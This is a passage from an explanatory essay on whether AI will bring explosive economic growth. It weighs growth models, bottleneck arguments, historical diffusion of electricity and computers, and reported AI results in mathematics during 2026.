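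Jones and Tonetti's main finding is that most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes just as cheap, so at first it saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

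This history supports the bottleneck argument, since machines that only got better at a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little. It also gives optimists some encouragement, because growth came from automating more tasks, which AI could do quickly. But the numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the historical finding loses most of its support.

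Jones and Tonetti also used the model to project future growth. They let machines take over research as well as production, so that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks can never be automated. This faster projection starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the actual rate, so its dates are too early.

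The two projections differ so much because of the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

feedback = (yearly improvement in people's own productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With the figures for private business, including an automation rate of 1.7%, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1. With an automation rate of 4%, as in computers, it is about 2. Growth eventually settles down if the feedback is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1 (or, with a growing population, exactly 1). The American economy appears to be close to this threshold, so small errors in the inputs could reverse the long-run prediction. They would matter much less for the next few decades, because even a feedback of 2 takes about forty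 years to produce an explosion.

The projections also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti projected income 19% above trend in 2060 in their January 2026 draft, compared with 13% in the March version. In the January draft, they also projected that growth would reach at least 5% within 75 years in every scenario. They warn in both drafts that the numbers may change.

Jones is less sceptical than the slow projection might suggest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will come later. He adds in the journal version, available in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), that AI is still likely to change the economy profoundly over several decades, and that growth could eventually exceed 5% a year. Jones went on leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026 to work for Anthropic,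 which had approached him after he finished the article.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas addressed the forecasts of Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas directly in September 2026. In their essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which OODA Loop carried, they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they do not offer it as a forecast, and they have bet money on a claim related to the essay's. They still describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capability has already begun.

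Moll and Imas concede that a standard textbook model can easily produce explosive growth. In the Solow model, which economics students learn early on, output comes from workers and capital. Extra machines add less and less if the number of workers stays the same, because there is nobody to run them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears. Output then rises in proportion to capital, and

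growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the United States invests 20% of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. A fully automated economy with the same figures would grow at 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or only 3% a year. If machines produced twice as much per dollar of capital, or people invested twice as much of their output, growth would be 11% a year, and nothing in the formula would slow it down.

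Moll and Imas argue that predictions of explosive growth rest on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

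#### Fast automation and regulated sectors

The historical record gives little reason to expect fast automation. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in computers. At those rates, automating half of what people still do takes about 41 years in private business and 17 in computers. AI could be much faster, because a language model can take on a new task from written instructions, whereas engineers had to design most earlier machines for one job, but firms would still have to organise the work. Imas and his co-authors argue in a separate paper, reported in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, that the timing may depend on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm.

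The law may also keep AI out of some sectors. Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about technology policy, argued in 2023 that AI would do little for growth if it could not change the sectors that hold growth back. An essay in The Gradient reports that he and the journalist Matt Yglesias pointed to regulation and complicated physical processes in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of American GDP. AI could even make some of these problems worse. In one of the essay's examples, a homeowner uses a language model to write a 1,000-page objection to a building project, and an official then has to answer it.

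Suppose a third of the economy does not improve at all and AI makes everything else unlimited. If σ is 0.5, output can at most triple, which is growth of 7.6% a year over 15 years. If σ is 0.3, it can rise by at most 60%, or 3.2% a year. The strict form of Dourado's argument is therefore enough to rule out 15 years of explosive growth, but it is hard to believe. Hospitals and builders employ many people to handle bills, schedules and designs, and AI could do much of that work under existing law. Governments can also change the rules, and would have a strong reason to if a rival country gained a visible lead by changing them first.

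#### What people would spend their money on

The assumption about spending amounts to denying that the Baumol effect will be strong. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, "relational goods" and scarce physical inputs as things people might spend more on instead. These obstacles differ in whether better AI could remove them. A messy job is a bottleneck only as long as AI cannot do it. In *Take the messy job*, Owens (2026) reports on a new book by three economists who argue that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest ones rather than the hardest, but they could turn out to be wrong if AI improves. A relational good is valuable because a person provides it, so better AI would not automate it, and land in a city centre stays scarce whatever AI can do.

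In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, complains that nearly all studies are about how much AI can raise productivity and few are about what the extra output would be for. She thinks growth comes from solving problems that people still have and care about, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply. Printing, which a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have expected to become the main source of growth, is now 0.5% of British GDP. Electricity generation is about 2%, though the modern economy could not run without it. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, and value to move towards human relationships, trust and perhaps handmade goods.

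Her figures are good evidence that a successful technology ends up as a small part of the economy, but weaker evidence that growth will be slow while this happens. Coyle notes that an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second by the late twentieth. People became richer as the price fell, and electricity's small share of the economy today does not measure how much they gained. If AI did something similar to many goods within 15 years, growth could be very fast during those years, even if AI later became as unremarkable as electric light. People might not want ten times as much of anything, but they could spend the extra money on better medicine or larger homes, and AI might help to produce both.

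#### Buyers, investment and cyberattacks

Some writers worry that nobody could afford the extra output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier essay on Imas's site, quotes Martin Ford, who argued that an economy built on mass markets must decline if automation takes away the wages of the people who buy the products. But when wages fall, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in tax. A slump would follow only if they did none of these on a large enough scale and governments failed to respond, which could happen, especially if the change is sudden.

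I think investment is a more serious constraint. Unless machines become more productive, the Solow formula with current American figures implies that growth of 10% a year requires investing 37.5% of output, nearly twice the present share. People would have to consume a smaller share of their income for years to be richer later. This is possible, since China has invested at about that rate for long periods, but American households and firms have never chosen to do so in peacetime.

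Jones argues that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the harm, because damage to one essential link can stop everything that depends on it. He suggests that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system. But a single cyberattack would cause a one-off loss of output, and growth might be unusually fast during the recovery. To keep growth below 10% for 15 years, attacks would have to be frequent, or fear of them would have to stop firms from using AI in important systems.

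#### Bottlenecks in research

Research also has slow steps. An essay in The Gradient describes a project in which one person has to summarise papers and another has to move fluids between test tubes. If AI does only the summaries, the project can still go no faster than the laboratory work. The essay also quotes Matt Clancy, who compared invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until everyone has finished, and said that with partial automation "we get no acceleration at all". That is too strong for the period in question, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow projection growth speeds up both in an economy that automates everything and in one where people must always do 3% of the tasks, and the two are indistinguishable for 75 years.

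According to EconoTimes, Imas and his co-authors present scenarios in which AI takes on all the non-physical work, with gains in scientific output ranging from a doubling in some fields to 15-fold in computer science and statistics. In the formula with σ at 0.5, a doubling would mean that AI does half of a field's work, and a 15-fold gain would mean that it does 93%. There is a separate dispute over whether AI research is one of the fast fields.

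#### Whether all five have to hold

The five assumptions are linked. An AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly would probably also automate a great deal of research, and the resulting profits would give firms a reason to invest. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five would therefore probably be higher than the 17% implied by independence.

A period of double-digit growth also doesn't strictly require explosive progress in technology. If AI automated 90% of the economy over 15 years and made those tasks ten times as productive, then with σ at 0.5, output would rise 5.3-fold, or 11.7% a year. That would be a very large change, but it doesn't require technology to keep accelerating. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger when applied to growth that continues at such rates after the automation is complete.

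### AI as a tool or as a workforce

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that economists treat AI as a tool when they should treat it as a supply of new workers. A better tool leaves its user as the bottleneck, whereas a new worker can do the user's job, learn a trade that is short of staff, or start a company. If AI systems can do these things, it makes little sense to fix a list of slow tasks in advance, because the new workers would go wherever labour was scarce. Moll and Imas argue that AI is different from a million extra workers dropped into the economy.

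The disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do. Today's chatbots are much closer to tools, and a system that cannot lift a patient cannot replace a nurse. But Byrnes's objection has some force against projections that assume past rates of automation will continue. The elasticity and automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's model come from a period when no machine could do most of what people do, and both could change once a machine can. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts comes largely from economists' belief in weak links.

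Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an AI workforce could cause explosive growth for three reasons. The first is increasing returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much, but some of them will also invent better methods, so output more than doubles. Human populations do not grow in proportion to income, so higher output does not bring a proportionally larger workforce. An AI workforce could grow as fast as people build chips, and each increase in output would pay for more chips. The second reason is the speed of that expansion. The third is the jump in output that follows a large amount of automation in a short period.

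The speed of automation helps to explain the high growth rates in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. In Epoch's model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI has automated about 50 to 70%. The researchers were surprised that growth rose so early. The simple formula gives a rough idea of how this is possible. With σ at 0.5, unlimited productivity in 30% of the economy raises output by 43%, which adds 2.4% a year if it happens over 15 years and almost 20% a year if it happens over two. Epoch's model includes other mechanisms, so this calculation does not reproduce its result, but it shows that economists can agree about bottlenecks and still reach very different growth rates.

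Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about the real world from such models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls Erdil and Besiroglu's report, and a similar one by Tom Davidson, useful as thought experiments but limited in method. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about thirty times larger within a century, and that there are not enough resources to make thirty times as much of what we have now. This objection is about how large the economy can eventually become. It is less relevant to whether the economy could grow tenfold in 15 years, particularly if much of the growth came from better goods and services rather than more of them.

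There are imperfect historical precedents. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu said that growth had already sped up by a similar factor with farming and again with industry, and that poorer countries had often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy existing technology, which the United States could not. But they also had to build power stations, factories and housing very quickly, so physical construction does not by itself keep growth in single digits. However, the debate also included a good warning that the further one takes a model from the setting it was meant to explain, the less one can trust its simplifications. That applies to Jones and Tonetti's projections as well as to Erdil and Besiroglu's.

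Optimists argue that robots could remove physical bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, calming a patient with dementia at night, and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the rewiring and also help build more robots. Growth would then be limited by how quickly machines can build other machines. With today's ratio of output to capital, an economy that needed no workers and reinvested everything it made would grow by 35% a year. The real figure would be lower because people would consume some of the output, and the calculation assumes that the robots exist and cost no more than the equipment firms use now. The Gradient's essay stressed how far robots lagged behind language models, but it dates from 2023 and may be out of date.

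Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. According to Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, he finds that growth in this economy follows the growth of computing power and no longer depends on human labour. People might still do some jobs, but those jobs would not hold back growth.

Professional sport is a harder case, since spectators want to watch people. Suppose 3% of spending always goes to things that only people can provide, and AI and robots make everything else unlimited within 15 years. Output would rise 33-fold with σ at 0.5 and about 4.5-fold with σ at 0.3. Even the lower figure means growth of a little over 10% a year. A small permanent bottleneck would therefore not prevent a period of explosive growth, though it would eventually end it.

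## How long earlier technologies took to spread

The growth rates in these models depend heavily on how many years automation takes, which sceptics usually estimate from history. Their main examples are the electrification of factories and the spread of computers. In both cases, productivity surged decades after the technology first went on sale.

### Electric motors in factories

According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Most factories then ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

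The first factory owners to buy large electric motors put them where the steam engines had been and kept the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one motor drove over a thousand looms. Later, many gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Firms no longer needed heavy shafts overhead, so they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

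Steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900. Electric motors provided just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year over the same decade, 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

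In his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David blamed the slow electrification of factories largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An owner whose steam-driven mill still worked had little reason to replace it. History News Network's account of David's paper adds that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, although light bulbs and generating stations had existed for about twenty years.

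David and Wright later gave a more complicated account. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities had built large central power stations and largely escaped regulation by town governments. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because the First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants. The surge of the 1920s therefore depended on several things happening at once, so a technology will not necessarily produce a surge just because it has been around for forty years.

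Even at its height, electrification did not bring explosive growth. Total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing between 1919 and 1929, but by only 14% in farming and 22% in the private economy as a whole, or 2% a year. Steam had been slower still, though James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's nineteenth-century gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

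### Computers and the Solow paradox

Robert Solow, whose growth model Moll and Imas use, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The microprocessor was then sixteen years old. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. David responded to it in his 1990 paper, using electrification to argue that computers would raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. He later defended the comparison against critics who thought the two technologies had little in common.

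The productivity gains from computing came within a few years. Output per hour in the United States grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, about twice as fast as before and after. A decade of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leaves output per hour about 16% higher. That is a substantial gain, but it came once, after some twenty-five years of cheap computing, and it was far smaller than what Amodei or Aschenbrenner expects from AI.

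### Four stages with separate speed limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades", because a new method has to pass through four stages before it has much effect. They call the last stage diffusion, though Narayanan also calls it "adaptation", which avoids confusion with diffusion as a whole. His slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give a way to measure each stage and some limits on its speed.

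| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Product development | Companies turn methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A system may be able to do a task but not do it reliably |
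| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Economic indicators | Reorganisation and law-making are slow |

Developers also need feedback from users, so a slow later stage can delay the earlier ones. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the game-playing program AlphaZero could play chess better than any human after three hours of practice against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took over two decades because a car that is still learning can kill people, so developers could let it onto new roads only gradually.

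Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

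They say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". That would make it a claim about slow diffusion alone, but it also depends on capability. Hospitals were right not to trust the sepsis software, and a version that caught nearly all cases would have met less resistance.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Interest in the essay grew after August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, did not treat this as support for their view. They had predicted slow effects, not weak models, so neither a poor release would confirm their view nor a breakthrough refute it. Their position is consistent, but it leaves few ways to test it in the near term. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025 and declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome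 depends on choices people have not yet made.

In the same guide they objected to the evidence for rapid adoption, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean people will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. This example also counts against their argument to some extent. OpenAI removed the need to learn about the feature with a single update, GPT-5, which switched people to a thinking model automatically when a question needed one, and use rose dramatically.

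They also conceded that the widespread feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast had a real cause, though they had earlier attributed it to a cognitive bias. People used to get access to a new technology gradually, as prices fell, whereas everyone gets a new AI feature at once and has to decide whether to use it. They thought this simultaneous access had made diffusion only slightly faster. In a footnote, they also conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, most likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

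By July 2026 that exception had become part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. He doubted that self-improvement in a laboratory would put everyone out of work, because obstacles such as regulation, unreliability and unwritten professional knowledge lie outside the laboratory. He also agreed, in one sense, with people who say that AGI is already here, because he thought today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, though that might take "a couple of decades".

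A technology that spreads slowly can still have a large effect. Suppose AI eventually makes half the economy's tasks almost free, which doubles output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Spread over twenty years, this adds 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, and over forty years it adds 1.7. Either would be a larger boost than computers gave, and would last longer. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the label of sceptics, doubt only how fast the change will come.

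In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat the delays as something to reduce. In it, they announced a research organisation in November to study the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and their effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they complain that people who correctly identify a bottleneck often stop there instead of asking how to widen it. If governments and firms take their advice, the forecast of decades could turn out to be too long.

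### Frey's verification tax

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will raise productivity as much as computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) says that computers made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. People could replace the slow method with the fast one because a source they found online was the same as the one on the library shelf, and a spreadsheet did the same arithmetic they had done before. AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or code, and its mistakes can look right, so someone with enough expertise to have done the work has to check it.

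The bottleneck is the limited time of people who can check AI's output and take responsibility for it. Frey calls the time they spend checking a "verification tax", and defines the net gain as the time AI saves in producing a draft minus this checking time. In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with invented citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court, and the opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did. Frey fears the shortage of checkers will get worse if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, who would have become the next checkers. He thinks AI could still deliver broad gains if courts, insurers and professions develop standards for checking it, but expects this to take much longer than the release of new models.

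His mechanism is plausible, but whether it keeps AI below the computer boom depends on two numbers. Let f be the share of working hours that AI takes over, and c the time people spend checking the result, as a fraction of the time they used to spend doing the work. If people use the hours they save equally well,

output per hour = 1 / (1 − f × (1 − c))

Matching the 16% gain from computers requires f × (1 − c) to reach about 0.14. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, AI has to take over about 28% of working hours. If checking takes 90% as long, even taking over every hour would raise output by only 11%. So for Frey to be right over the long run, either checking has to take nearly as long as doing the work, or AI has to take over a fairly small share of working hours. He has a better case for the next few years, when that share is likely to be small.

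The time people spend checking AI's work can also fall. Frey accepts that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test, and better models make fewer errors. Managers check new employees closely and then less often as trust grows, and they could treat an AI system the same way if its mistakes became rare and predictable. Frey says that AI will underwhelm "not because the technology is weak", but the size of the bottleneck he describes depends a good deal on how reliable the technology becomes.

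### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human ability. The project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital that buys software for predicting sepsis needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the question. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

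Figures on AI use need careful reading because "uses AI" evidently covers anything from dictation to diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys cannot be measuring the same habit in the same group of doctors.

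The AI Futures Project also argues that AI is easy to adopt because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal, without redesigning the office. More capable systems could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by assisting with the intellectual and bureaucratic work of refitting factories, or by persuading officials to cut red tape. The project's scenario also does not require everyone to adopt AI quickly. It depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies have few rules to follow and know their own products well.

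Finally, the forecasters doubt that the speed limits are fixed. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so they argue that the limit must come from how inefficiently present systems learn. They see no reason why AI could never learn as efficiently as people do. This is a good answer to the claim about driving, but it works less well for changes in the law, which don't happen faster because someone learned quickly. The idea that AI will persuade officials to cut red tape also assumes that officials will want its advice and that voters will let them take it.

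### First use and heavy use

One side often measures how many people have used a technology at all, while the other measures how much of their work those people do with it.

| Technology | People who use it | Share of work done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories, from 1883 | – | about 0.3% of power for machinery in 1889, just over 50% in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 |
| Personal computers in the United States | 20% within three years of the first mass-market product | – |
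| Generative AI in the United States, from late 2022 | 40% of adults in August 2024, 62% in May 2026 | 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024 |

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer when measured by first use, according to the May 2026 figure in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also ranks AI ahead of the internet. But this comparison favors AI, because early computers were expensive and people who bought one presumably meant to use it, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

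Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to count hours. They give a range of 0.125 to 0.875% for the increase in output per hour, assuming AI made the hours in the table 25% more productive. They think it "quite possible" that AI, measured by intensity of use, has spread much more slowly than the personal computer did. This is a conjecture, since a fair test would require knowing how many hours people spent on computers in the early 1980s.

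AI does not seem to be spreading more slowly than electricity did at the same age. Devine's figures put electric motors in American factories at a little over 15,000 horsepower in 1889, out of 5.8 million for all machinery. Six years after their first use in a factory, motors supplied about 0.3% of the power. Even on the lowest estimate, generative AI took less than two years to be used for more than 0.3% of working hours. The comparison is rough because horsepower and hours are different units, and an hour spent with a chatbot is not an hour of work that the chatbot does.

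It is also unclear whether adoption always takes as long as it once did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that people have taken up new technologies more quickly over time, while Narayanan sees no such trend. A November 2026 talk to historians, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

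### How well the analogy fits

Steam, electricity and computers make a very small sample, and the length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen. Computers took about 25 years to raise productivity growth, counting from the microprocessor in 1971, but more than 40 counting from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s. AI is four years old if it began with ChatGPT and about seventy if it began with the research that Bhidé counts. If the earlier date is right, AI has already had more time than electricity needed. Scholars also don't agree on which technologies are comparable. David and Wright complain that so many have been named as general-purpose technologies that "the concept may be getting out of hand", and the typical delay can be made longer or shorter by choosing different ones.

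The causes of past delays are a better guide to how fast AI will spread than their length. David's main cause, that old factories were too good to pull down, hardly applies to office work, because firms can run AI over the internet on computers they already own. It would apply to robots that need new buildings. Firms still need to reorganise work to use AI, and prices, wages and regulation still influence how fast they adopt it.

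The analogy is weakest where it treats AI as a tool that people must learn to use, which Byrnes also criticises economists for doing. An electric motor could not design a factory around itself, but a language model can already write some of the software that connects it to a company's records, and a more capable one might plan the reorganisation and train the staff. The parts of the delay that consist of skilled work should shrink as AI gets better at that work. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can.

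That goes too far, because some delays come from people's choices, the physical world or the law rather than a shortage of skill. A company may refuse to let an AI system reorganise it, however well the system would do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that companies will keep people in charge. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and past adoption rates are poor evidence about whether people will follow it. Narayanan also points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. AI might find better drugs to test, but most patients could not get them much sooner unless regulators changed the rules.

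## What AI systems can already do, on tests and on real work

A firm that doesn't use AI may be refusing a capable system or waiting for one good enough to use, so how long AI takes to spread depends partly on what it can do now. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In 2025 AI's record there was still modest. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In the autumn of 2026 AI settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics, with human help that ranged from a good deal to almost none.

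### Mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a limit on how much the true count of primes can differ from an estimate based on this rule. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the estimate's error to about a million, the square root of a trillion.

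In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed but improved a bound on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

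The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step of an argument follows from earlier ones. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library of standard mathematics confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, proves the right statement, and passes several independent checking programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

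Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for months on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus concluded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone.

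People seem to have done much less for most of the 377 results that OpenAI had released on 6 October. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI's model wrote all 722 papers, and a person edited only one. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But the model solved fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted.

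That release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which settled a question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. It also included faster ways to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and the new ones take very slightly fewer. In November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no method can do better within the usual mathematical model. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that this result has a Lean proof. With a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, but these formulas ignore constant factors, which can easily outweigh such a difference. The new method may therefore not be faster on a real machine.

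Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. The method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades, but the best earlier method was already so close to this speed that users would hardly notice the improvement.

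On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match it continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, establishes that one such sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It does not cover further claims in the papers, such as that there are infinitely many. Human mathematicians had laid some of the groundwork. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, says that one of the model's two arguments follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The Lean proof uses the other argument.

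Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reports that on 7 December Alpöge announced a proof of the abc conjecture and solutions to many other well-known questions about numbers. He and a colleague had again relied heavily on Claude.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Some critics accept that these proofs are correct but see little value in them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide rests on thirteen assumptions it does not prove.

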